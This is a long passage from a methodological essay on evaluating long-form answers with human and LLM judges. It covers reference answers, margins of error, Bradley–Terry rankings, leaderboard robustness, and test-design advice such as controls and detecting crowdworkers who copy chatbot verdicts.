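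The workers may not have judged well without the reference either. Their scores with the article correlated at 0.926 with their scores without it across the 12 systems, and both rose with summary length. Among four workers studied more closely, a worker's rating of a summary was easier to predict from their own rating without the article (0.40) than from the other workers' ratings (0.19). With the reference, the workers seem to have followed the tastes of the website's editors instead of their own, which included a preference for longer summaries.

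The experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing a reference, because the question changed too. Workers with the article judged whether a summary covered what was important, and workers with the reference judged whether the summary was similar to it. If you ask people how similar two texts are, they will mark down a difference even when they think it's an improvement.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that answer keys raise agreement mainly because judges answer small factual questions instead of giving an overall verdict. Alpha was 0.22 when judges saw the article and 0.27 when they saw the reference, so the reference alone added little. In another procedure, the researchers split each reference into short facts, and workers only had to say whether a summary contained each one. Alpha for the resulting scores was 0.76, though the comparison is rough because this figure covers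 more summaries and two further collections. The kappa for *LFQA-E* may likewise depend more on its list of key points than on the quality of its references.

A list of points could help judges even without a reference answer if experts drew it up from several sources. It could also change what judges care about, as the error checklist in Hosking and colleagues' experiment may have done.

### Giving the reference to an LLM judge

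LLM judges can use a reference in much the same way. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare 1,752 pairs of model responses without a reference, then tested whether LLM judges matched these verdicts more often when given a human-written answer. GPT-4's agreement rose the most, from 59.4% to 62.6%. GPT-4 Turbo and a large Llama model gained less than two points, and a small Llama model's agreement fell.

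The gains depended on the kind of task. On questions with the answer in a supplied passage, the large Llama model's score rose from 64.8% to 73.0%. Brainstorming requests, such as what to look for when buying a car, are the most like long-form questions. On these, the same model's score fell from 65.3% to 62.5%, and none of the four judges gained more than 0.1 points.

For questions with one correct answer, the quality of the reference matters a great deal. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of an arithmetic error, the reference gives an area of zero and states that there is no triangle. The area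 is 3, so a judge who trusted this reference would mark the correct answer wrong.

Correct references written or corrected by people helped most when the LLM judge didn't know the answer. When GPT-4o graded responses to questions it had answered incorrectly, its agreement score with human graders was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with a reference it had written and 0.67 with the human reference. The human graders saw the same human reference, which probably raised the last figure. This matters little for a question with one clear answer, such as the area of a triangle, but on an open-ended question a person and a model could agree because both relied on the same incomplete reference.

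### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published study in which judges compared pairs of long answers with the reference randomly shown or hidden and everything else kept the same. Karpinska and colleagues used ratings of stories, Liu and colleagues changed the question along with the reference, and Fan, Ling and colleagues gave every judge an answer key.

The experiment would not be difficult to run. Lay judges would all answer "Which answer is better?" about the same pairs. For each pair, the experimenters would randomly assign each judge to see no reference, one correct reference, or a second correct reference that made different points. Subject experts who had seen neither reference would check the facts and pick the better answer in advance. With about 325 pairs and two judges per pair in each condition, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise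 in agreement from 65% to 75%.

If a reference helps lay judges by teaching them the subject, either of two different references should bring their choices closer to the experts'. If judges mostly look for answers that resemble the reference, those shown the same reference will agree more with each other, but those shown different references will more often pick different winners. Measuring agreement only among judges shown the same reference would not distinguish these two cases.

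The researchers could also ask half the judges in each condition to list, before choosing, the points a good answer needs. Those without a reference would come up with the points themselves. This would show how much of any improvement comes from the reference and how much from working through a list.

Another condition could give judges a reference with one deliberate error, such as the claim that blood thinners dissolve clots. One of the two answers would repeat the claim, and the other would correctly deny it. The share of votes that moved to the wrong answer would measure how far lay judges trust a reference over an answer that contradicts it. LLM judges couldn't replace lay judges here, because a model may disregard a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training.

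## From single comparisons to a ranking of systems

The crowdworkers who rated GPT-2's stories alongside human ones barely agreed about individual stories, but their average ratings were clearly higher for the human stories, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. The typical error in a win rate based on *n* independent votes is proportional to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the votes halves it.

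Collecting more votes doesn't reduce an error that most judges share. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one wins 55% of the votes because its answers are longer. With 100 votes, the usual 95% interval would include the correct figure of 50% about 83% of the time. With 1,000 votes, it would include it only 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around 55%. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports this pattern for automated evaluation on Chatbot Arena data, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

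### The margin of error in the 2021 votes

If a system wins a share *p* of *n* decisive votes (votes that aren't ties), the standard error of its win rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have asked. Here are the results for Krishna and colleagues' main comparisons, without the ties:

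| Comparison | Votes | Share for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers against the low-randomness system | 138 to 29 | 83% | 77% to 88% |
| Human answers against the high-randomness system | 203 to 49 | 81% | 76% to 85% |
| Relevant against random documents, low randomness | 78 to 64 | 55% | 47% to 63% |
| Relevant against random documents, high randomness | 52 to 63 | 45% | 36% to 54% |

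The human answers' lead is far too large to be due to chance. The intervals for both document tests include 50%, but that doesn't show that relevant and random documents produce equally good answers. The third row is also compatible with a 60% preference for answers written from relevant documents, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

To show that two systems are nearly equal, researchers must first decide which differences are too small to matter, then collect enough votes for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that range. For a range of 45% to 55%, they would need at least 385 decisive votes, even if the votes split evenly. The two document tests combined give 130 votes to 127 and an interval of 44% to 57%. This makes a large average benefit unlikely, but the average could hide a benefit for one version and a loss for the other.

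The simple formula also fails for lopsided results. On factual correctness, the human answers won 65 to 2, and the formula gives an interval of 93% to 101%. The Wilson interval, which cannot go above 100%, runs from 90% to 99%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that the usual intervals are unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred items or fewer, and most A/B tests in this field are that small.

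### How many votes to collect

Researchers can turn the calculation round and ask how many votes they need to detect a preference of a given size. They usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance that the test will find the preference if it exists. Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to votes, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (*p* − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two systems are nearly even. Detecting a true preference of 60% therefore takes about 195 independent decisive votes, and detecting one of 55% takes about 780, because halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of votes needed.

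Ties increase the number of votes needed. In the low-randomness document test, 26% of the votes were ties. At that rate, researchers would have to collect about 265 votes to get 195 decisive ones, and about 1,060 to get 780. The test had 142 decisive votes, which gave it roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a 60% preference but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 55% one.

### Votes that count for less

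These calculations assume that every vote is independent. But a judge who likes brevity will tend to favour the briefer system every time, and several judges who read the same weak answer will tend to reject it together. The design effect measures how much information such votes lose:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of votes in each group, such as all the votes by one judge, and ρ is the correlation between two votes from the same group. The votes are effectively independent if ρ is 0, while every vote after the first in a group adds no information if ρ is 1. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

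Twenty volunteers cast all of the votes in the 2021 tests, though Krishna and colleagues don't say how many each person cast. Suppose the 167 decisive votes on human and machine answers were spread evenly, at 8.35 per volunteer, and ρ was 0.1. The design effect would be 1 + 7.35 × 0.1 = 1.74, so the 167 votes would count as about 96 independent votes. The interval would widen from 77–88% to 75–90%, which still leaves the human answers far ahead. The same assumptions would widen the interval for the low-randomness document test to 45–65%.

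Losses can be much larger, as in Miller's example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he accounted for questions that shared a passage, the standard error of a model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. The questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

Similar problems affect human ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated one model that rated comments the way people do and a worse one with 30% of its ratings scrambled, then checked how many ratings it took to tell them apart. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough on seven of eight measures, but when it kept each batch together, four of those seven needed 2,500 and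 the other three 1,000.

The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few sizes, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. The design effect also predicts an increase.

Standard errors can be adjusted for clustering, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that the adjusted errors still tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Twenty judges may well be too few clusters, however many votes each judge casts.

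### What extra judges buy

Researchers often have several people judge each pair and use the majority verdict. If there is a correct verdict, and each of five judges independently has a 70% chance of choosing it, the majority is correct when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Now suppose the wrong answer is more fluent, and this draws enough judges away that each has only a 45% chance of being right. The majority is then worse than a single judge, and adding judges makes it worse still:

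| Judges per pair | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% |

An average accuracy of 70% doesn't guarantee the improvement in the middle column. Suppose half the pairs are easy and judges are right on them 95% of the time, while the other half are misleading and judges are right on them 45% of the time. One judge is then right 70% of the time on average. A majority vote of five judges is right on 99.9% of the easy pairs and 41% of the misleading ones, which also averages about 70%. We therefore can't tell how much a majority vote will help from a study that reports only the average accuracy of its judges.

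To estimate a system's win rate, it is usually better to collect votes on new questions than to add votes on the same ones. If the share of judges who prefer system A varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, votes on the same question have a correlation ρ of 1/3. Miller uses the same distribution to work out how many times to sample a model's answer to each question. With ρ at 1/3, 300 votes are worth 300 independent votes if one judge votes on each of 300 questions, 180 if three judges vote on each of 100 questions, and about 129 if five judges vote on each of 60 questions.

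*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that, for a fixed number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make results more reproducible than using more items, probably because some measures depend on how opinion divides on each item. In Pandita and colleagues' tests on a set of offensiveness ratings, measures that compared the whole spread of ratings worked best with 60 to 100 ratings per item, while precision and recall, which use only the most common rating, worked best with one. A win rate is a simple average, so it gains more from new questions.

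### Fitting a Bradley–Terry model by hand

A win rate compares two systems. To rank several, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each vote from the difference between two systems' hidden scores. The fitted scores are those that make the observed votes most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, at these scores, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

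Suppose judges compare human reference answers, a new system and an old system, with 100 decisive votes for each pairing.

| Pairing | Votes | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against new system | 60 to 40 | 60.3 to 39.7 |
| New system against old system | 60 to 40 | 60.3 to 39.7 |
| Reference against old system | 70 to 30 | 69.7 to 30.3 |

The references have 130 wins, the new system 100 and the old system 70. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the new system's score to 0. The votes are symmetrical around it, so the references score *d* and the old system −*d*. The model's formula gives the references' expected wins, which have to equal 130:

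100 / (1 + e^−*d*) + 100 / (1 + e^−2*d*) = 130.

A value of *d* = 0.40 gives 128.9 wins, which is too few, and *d* = 0.45 gives 132.2, which is too many. At *d* = 0.417 the total is 130.0, so the scores are 0.417, 0 and −0.417. The predictions are within half a vote of the data.

The model can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody made. If nobody had compared the references with the old system, the other two results would give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a win rate of 69%. Public leaderboards can use this method to rank dozens of systems without enough votes on every pair.

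Leaderboards often include ties in the same calculation as decisive votes. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena entered each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and each tie as one win for each model. This is equivalent to the half-vote rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each model, with all the counts doubled.

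### When preferences go in a circle

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that votes are independent and that a single score captures everything about an answer that affects the choice. A single score implies that preferences are transitive. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time.

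Three perfectly consistent judges can break this rule. Suppose A is the most thorough answer, B the clearest and C the shortest, and the judges rank them as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who values thoroughness | A | B | C |
| Judge who values clarity | B | C | A |
| Judge who values brevity | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, but the actual splits are all two to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that one person's choices can also form a cycle if a different quality decides each comparison.

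When preferences form a circle, the ranking can depend on how often each pair of systems was compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%, but A and B have 200 votes between them while the other pairings have 100 each. The fitted model ranks A first and predicts that it will beat C about 52% of the time, although A lost to C in 60% of their votes. A ranks first only because it was compared more often with B, which it usually beats, than with C.

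It is unclear how common such circles are among human judges of long answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more violations of transitivity than chance would produce for every combination of language model and dataset it tested, but it studied choices made by the models, not by people.

A single ranking appears to hide differences between groups of people. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided about 89,000 Arena votes into groups and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each. Each language's ranking predicted votes in that language better than the overall ranking did, but rankings for particular tasks helped much less. The researchers appear to have scored each ranking on the votes used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, which would make some improvement inevitable.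 But random groups of votes didn't produce such distinct rankings, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Different judges, same ranking

*Whose Gold?* (August 2026) examines whether using experts or crowdworkers as judges affects a ranking. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair.

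Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair, so a split within either group left no majority, and the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. The main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet ranking the six models by the experts' votes gave the same order as ranking them by the crowdworkers' votes.

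In MT-Bench, the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts judged the same answers. The two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases but again produced identical rankings of six models.

The 9.2% can't show how much the kind of judge matters, because two pairs of judges from the same group would also sometimes pick opposite winners. Suppose that in every comparison 80% of judges prefer the same answer, whether or not they are experts, and nobody calls a tie. When both pairs of judges were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. MultiPref has too few judges per comparison to check how often two crowdworkers disagree with two other crowdworkers.

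The paper's other comparison has a similar problem. Three LLM judges matched the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than the experts' majority. This could mean that the judges share the crowdworkers' preferences, but the experts' majority may also have been harder for anyone to predict because the experts often disagreed with each other.

As the paper argues, the identical rankings are weak evidence that the choice of judges doesn't matter. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, so the gap between two neighbouring models typically changed by 2.6 points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and, by the paper's estimate, had a 38% chance of swapping places, but they kept their order.

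The paper then estimates how likely a switch of judges is to change the order of a larger ranking:

| Models ranked | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

These figures assume that the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates as the original six, and that changing the judges shifts each model independently, by normally distributed amounts with the spread seen in MultiPref. With ten models, a typical change of 2.6 points has about a 20% chance of closing any given gap of 2.2 points. The chance that all nine gaps remain is about 0.8⁹, or 0.14.

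As a check, the paper resampled the MultiPref pairs and found that the order changed 28% of the time, which matches its estimate for six models. But the match seems to be a coincidence. The real gaps were uneven (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points), and for those gaps the same formula gives about a 60% chance that the order changes. If we reduce the typical change until the formula gives 28% for the real gaps, the chance for ten evenly spaced models falls from 86% to about 25%, but for twenty it is still about 98%.

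So the figure for ten models is very uncertain, but a crowded ranking of twenty will probably change somewhere if different people judge the answers. The change might be trivial, such as the 14th and 15th models swapping places.

The rule for settling split votes can affect a ranking more than the choice of voters. The paper tried five rules, and under four of them experts and crowdworkers ranked the models identically. The other rule resolved splits in favour of the first response, then a tie, then the second, and under it four of the six models held different places in the two rankings. Reversing that order removed the differences. The paper attributes this to MultiPref's votes favouring the second response by 1.78 to 1.

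### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the result.

| Collection | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
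| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, the 1106 model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote changes a score in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. A loss counts 0.95 against a model with a predicted 95% chance of winning, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

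The two votes may have been careless, but deleting them wouldn't make the ranking more accurate. The search covered only votes that held the second-placed model back, and a similar search would presumably find odd results that hurt the leader.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise on the same Chatbot Arena votes. They had to remove five votes, or reverse three, to change the leader. Huang and colleagues' figure was two, and the difference may come from how each team handled ties. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved.

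The result looks dramatic largely because the votes were carefully selected. If two votes out of 57,477 can reverse the order of two models, the models were practically tied, and a confidence interval would already have shown this. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that putting a lower-ranked model clearly ahead, with no overlap between the intervals, took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the order.

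Intervals don't remove the problem completely. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where a single model held first place even after allowing for uncertainty, but lost that sole lead when a small fraction of votes were removed. Someone who wants to manipulate a ranking can also choose which votes to cast, so a ranking that withstands random changes can still be vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. Expert judges can't be the whole reason, since MT-Bench's top ranking was also fairly robust when a language model did the judging (40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.67%). MT-Bench also compares only six models, so its top model may have had a bigger lead.

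## How to design a trustworthy test

The designer of an A/B test needs to know what the result is supposed to show before recruiting anyone, because some faults can't be fixed after the votes are collected. For example, Gienapp and colleagues never asked their crowdworkers which answer was more factually correct, so no later analysis of their 1,352 pairs can show which answers the crowdworkers would have chosen on that question.

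### The claim and the judges

"System A is better than system B" is too vague to test. A more useful claim is that adults who don't know the subject prefer A's explanations of everyday science to B's. This specifies the readers, the questions and the kind of quality being compared, so the tester knows who should judge and what they should read. Accuracy needs a separate check by someone who knows the subject.

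A short lesson before the task seems an obvious way to get more out of lay judges. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three kinds. They first had 780 untrained crowdworkers read five stories, news articles or recipes each and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 but only 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. Another 1,170 people then judged the GPT-3 passages after some training:

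| Training | Correct | Pay for the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | $1.25 |
| Three practice passages, with the answers explained | 55% | $1.75 |
| Three practice pairs, each with a human and a machine text | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference, and only when the three types of text were combined.

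Spotting a machine is a different skill from choosing the better answer. If GPT-3's recipes were as good as the human ones, there was no difference in quality for a judge to notice. The reasons workers gave for their guesses are more relevant to A/B tests. Untrained workers mostly cited spelling, grammar and style, or their beliefs about what machines could do. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons that concerned the content of the text rose from 24.6% without training to 50.0% after the practice passages. A few worked examples take little effort to add and are therefore probably worth including, although the experiment didn't show that they lead to better verdicts.

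Longer training can have a larger effect. Fan and colleagues gave their *LFQA-E* annotators a practice test that would take about four hours at seven minutes an item. But a test like this also screens out people who judge answers differently, which raises agreement whether or not the instructions are good.

### The questions

The questions should be a random sample of what the intended readers ask. They should also be new, because a system may have seen the answers to older questions in training, as happened with the paraphrased questions in ELI5. Fan and colleagues took forum questions from the previous six months and questions from exam papers that nobody had put online.

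They also had GPT-4o remove unclear questions, which it did with 97% accuracy in a check. This makes judging easier, but real users ask unclear questions too, and a system that handles them well gets no credit for it. Test designers can keep such questions by adding a sentence about who is asking, as Malaviya and colleagues did at greater length.

If a test compares human answers with those of systems, the human writers should get the same question, word limit and sources as the systems. Cleaning up existing human answers is riskier. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase their human answers to remove links and other clutter, and found no new errors in a sample of 100. That was fine for testing automatic judges, but a test of whether people prefer human writing can't use a machine's paraphrase of it.

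### What judges have time to check

Judges in different studies have worked at very different speeds:

| Study | Judges | Time | Pay | What the pace allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues (ELI5, 2021) | Volunteers | 2 minutes a pair | None | Reading both answers and perhaps looking up one claim |
| Gienapp and colleagues (CrowdRAG-25) | Crowdworkers | 25 minutes for 15 pairs | $5.50, or $13.20 an hour | Reading both answers quickly and forming an impression |
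| Fan and colleagues (*LFQA-E*) | People with a relevant background | 7 minutes a pair | $2 for 4 to 6 pairs, or about $3 to $4 an hour | Comparing both answers with the points in a reference |
| Xu and colleagues | Experts | 15 to 30 minutes a pair | $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour | Weighing the main claims and writing a paragraph of reasons |
| Hwang and colleagues | Experts | 45 to 50 minutes for three reports | $31 an hour, or about $25 a set | Reading three long reports and ranking them |

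In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts took 90 minutes per set when they also rated separate qualities and checked five to eight claims in each report against the cited sources.

Pay hasn't risen with expertise. The slowest experts in Xu et al. earned about half as much per hour as the crowdworkers in Gienapp et al. A flat fee also means that careful judges earn less per hour, because they take longer.

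A minimum completion time removes the raters who rush the most, but only if it is long enough. Gienapp and colleagues rejected anyone who finished 15 pairs in under 10 minutes. That is 40 seconds a pair, about half the time a fast reader needs to read both answers, so 20 minutes would have been a better limit.

A thorough fact check takes far longer than most of these judges had. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) split long summaries into short units, usually clauses, and had freelancers check each one against the original story. The median time was 41 seconds per unit. By their figures, a unit is about 10 words long, so a 250-word answer would have about 25 units and take about 17 minutes to check, or over half an hour for a pair. The freelancers already had the story, but somebody checking a general explanation has to find a source first, which adds time.

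Pointing judges to the relevant passages also didn't help much. When software highlighted the sentences most likely to support or contradict a unit, the freelancers were right 92% of the time, compared with 93% without highlights, and took 48 seconds instead of 41. Highlights sped up the first few units, but most freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they still needed to read the whole source. If judges are to use sources, the budget has to include time to read them.

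For most A/B tests, it is more realistic to have a few experts check the facts and a larger group of readers state their preferences than to ask everyone to do both.

### Choosing, marking errors and checking clauses

Judges can pick the better of two texts, or they can mark the errors in each and let the researchers work out a winner. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats of these kinds. The same three professional translators judged each translation in every format.

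| | Marking errors in one translation at a time | Marking errors in two side by side | Choosing the better, without marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Time per translation | – | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Marking errors side by side gave the highest agreement in both languages, though the gain was small for Chinese. It probably helped by making translators more consistent. When two translations contained the same error, translators working on one text at a time often marked it in only one, which makes equally good translations look different. Seeing the two together raised consistency on shared errors from 27% to 68% for Chinese and from 45% to 79% for German.

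Some of that gain may come from practice. The translators marked single texts in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so by then they had another year's experience and had already seen the translations. Consistency also rose between translations that had not appeared side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing texts sharpened the translators' standards in general, but familiarity with the texts would also raise consistency.

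Choosing the better translation barely improved agreement over marking errors in one translation at a time. But it took only a third as long as marking errors side by side, so the same money buys three votes instead of one marked comparison. Three votes on three different questions will usually be worth more for estimating a win rate, but the marks are necessary for finding out what is wrong with a system's answers. Marking errors in two 250-word answers would be harder than in these texts, which averaged 32 words for Chinese and 72 for German. In both side-by-side formats, the translators agreed most on the shortest texts.

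For long texts, the *LongEval* team found a bigger gain from dividing up the work. Three people judged how faithful each of 120 summaries was to its source, either by rating the whole summary or by marking each unit as right or wrong. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between people's scores for the same summary was:

| Source of the summaries | Whole summary | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
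| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this drop may be arithmetic, because a unit-by-unit score averages about twenty yes-or-no answers, and averages vary less than single ratings. Scores also bunch together if most units are correct, which reduces the standard deviation without helping judges tell summaries apart. But the unit-by-unit scores also gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics matched human judgment, and bunching alone wouldn't do that, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

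Checking a random half of the units halves the work. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between judges rose by 30 to 40%. This makes unit checks practical for the experts who check facts, though they are too slow to ask of every judge.

### Wording, ties and order

The main question should name the reader and the purpose, as in "Which answer would be more useful to someone who is curious about this but has never studied it?" Specific questions work best in plain words. For example, Gienapp and colleagues asked which answer "looks at more aspects of the topic" rather than which had broader coverage.

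An overall vote is a poor substitute for these specific questions. In the near-expert experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the LLM judge's coverage scores matched the experts' ratings of coverage on 58.3% of pairs but their overall preferences on only 25.0%. A designer who cares about coverage therefore has to ask about it directly. Each extra question takes time, so two or three are probably enough.

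Asking judges whether the choice was difficult, as Xu and colleagues did, takes a second or two and helps to separate near-ties from real disputes. If two judges both found the choice easy but picked different answers, they probably want different things.

Judges should be able to call a tie or say that both answers are poor, and the designer should decide in advance how to count those votes. Each system should appear on the left in half of every judge's pairs. A session of 15 pairs is probably not too long, since Gienapp and colleagues' workers agreed about as much on the second half of their 15 pairs (an alpha of 0.20) as on the first (0.19).

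### Four kinds of control

Some pairs belong in a test because the designer already knows something about them.

Comparing a system with a deliberately broken version shows whether a supposed improvement makes any difference, as Krishna and colleagues did using random documents. Judges who see no difference may just be careless, so the test also needs a comparison they should find easy. A simpler check is to include an answer to a different question, which catches judges who aren't reading.

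Repeating a pair later, with the answers in the opposite order, measures how consistent judges are. If they change which answer they prefer on a third of the repeated pairs, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, this inconsistency can explain much of the disagreement between judges.

A planted error tests whether votes reflect accuracy. The designer takes an accurate answer, makes a copy with one important claim changed, and has judges choose between the two. *LongEval* is a good model for writing such errors. It altered 50 units by swapping names or adding a "not", then adjusted the surrounding text so that nothing else contradicted the change. Its freelancers separated true units from false ones 93% of the time, but they were asked whether each unit was true, one at a time. A judge comparing two whole answers isn't pointed to a particular claim or asked whether it is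 true. If only half the judges pick the accurate version, the votes are not evidence of accuracy, however many there are.

A length-matched pair is two systems' answers to the same question with nearly equal word counts. If system A wins 60% of all pairs but only 50% of the matched ones, length may explain its lead, but questions that get equally long answers can also differ in other ways, such as having simpler answers. This check requires no extra votes and doesn't depend on the regression that voting sites use to adjust for style.

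### Judges who ask a chatbot

A test designer should assume that some judges will paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of crowdworkers had used language models for a summarising task. That estimate is a poor guide to how many judges use chatbots today, because it concerns writing rather than judging and dates from 2023, since when chatbots have become much more capable.

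Like any bias that many judges share, the bias from chatbot votes doesn't shrink as more votes are collected. If 20% of votes come from a chatbot that prefers system A on 80% of pairs, and the genuine judges are evenly split, A's win rate will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues developed a way to find these judges without knowing any correct verdicts. The researcher first asks a chatbot to judge the same pairs, then groups the pairs by its verdict. Within each group, a judge's score is

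agreement with another judge on the same pair − agreement with that judge's vote on a different pair.

Take the pairs where the chatbot chose A, and suppose that the other judges chose A on 70% of them.

| | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 75% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Judge who copies the chatbot | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Judge who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

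The copier votes A on every pair in this group, so its vote is the same whichever pair the other judge was looking at. The careful judge votes A 70% of the time and tends to reject A on the same pairs as the other judges, because they have read the answers and noticed things the chatbot didn't. Plain agreement would have put the copier only five points behind the careful judge.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences between chatbot responses, after replacing some of the judges with simulated cheats. Each cheat copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Given one genuine judge and one cheat, the method scored the genuine judge higher 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best of four other methods.

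Real cheats may be harder to catch. The method works best when the researcher queries the same chatbot as the cheats. If the researcher doesn't know which one they used, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest trying several and using each judge's lowest score. The method isn't reliable against people who read the answers and then mix their own opinion with the chatbot's. The judges in this dataset rated about 180 pairs each, and a score based on 15 would be very noisy. As with MACE, an honest judge with unusual tastes can also get a low score, so a low score is a reason to look more closely at a judge, not to delete their votes automatically.

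The people who write reference answers also need checking. Gienapp and colleagues saved their writers' text every 0.3 seconds and replayed each session, looking for pasted passages, sudden jumps in length and typing without corrections. To get 903 acceptable answers, they had 86 redone because the writers failed these checks or the spam screening.

### What to report

Readers can judge a test only if they know how it worked, and researchers often leave this out. *LongEval* surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 had people evaluate the summaries. Of those 44, nine described the instructions or the interface, 12 included any statistical analysis and two released the individual ratings. In 33 of the papers, several people judged each summary, but only 12 reported how well the judges agreed.

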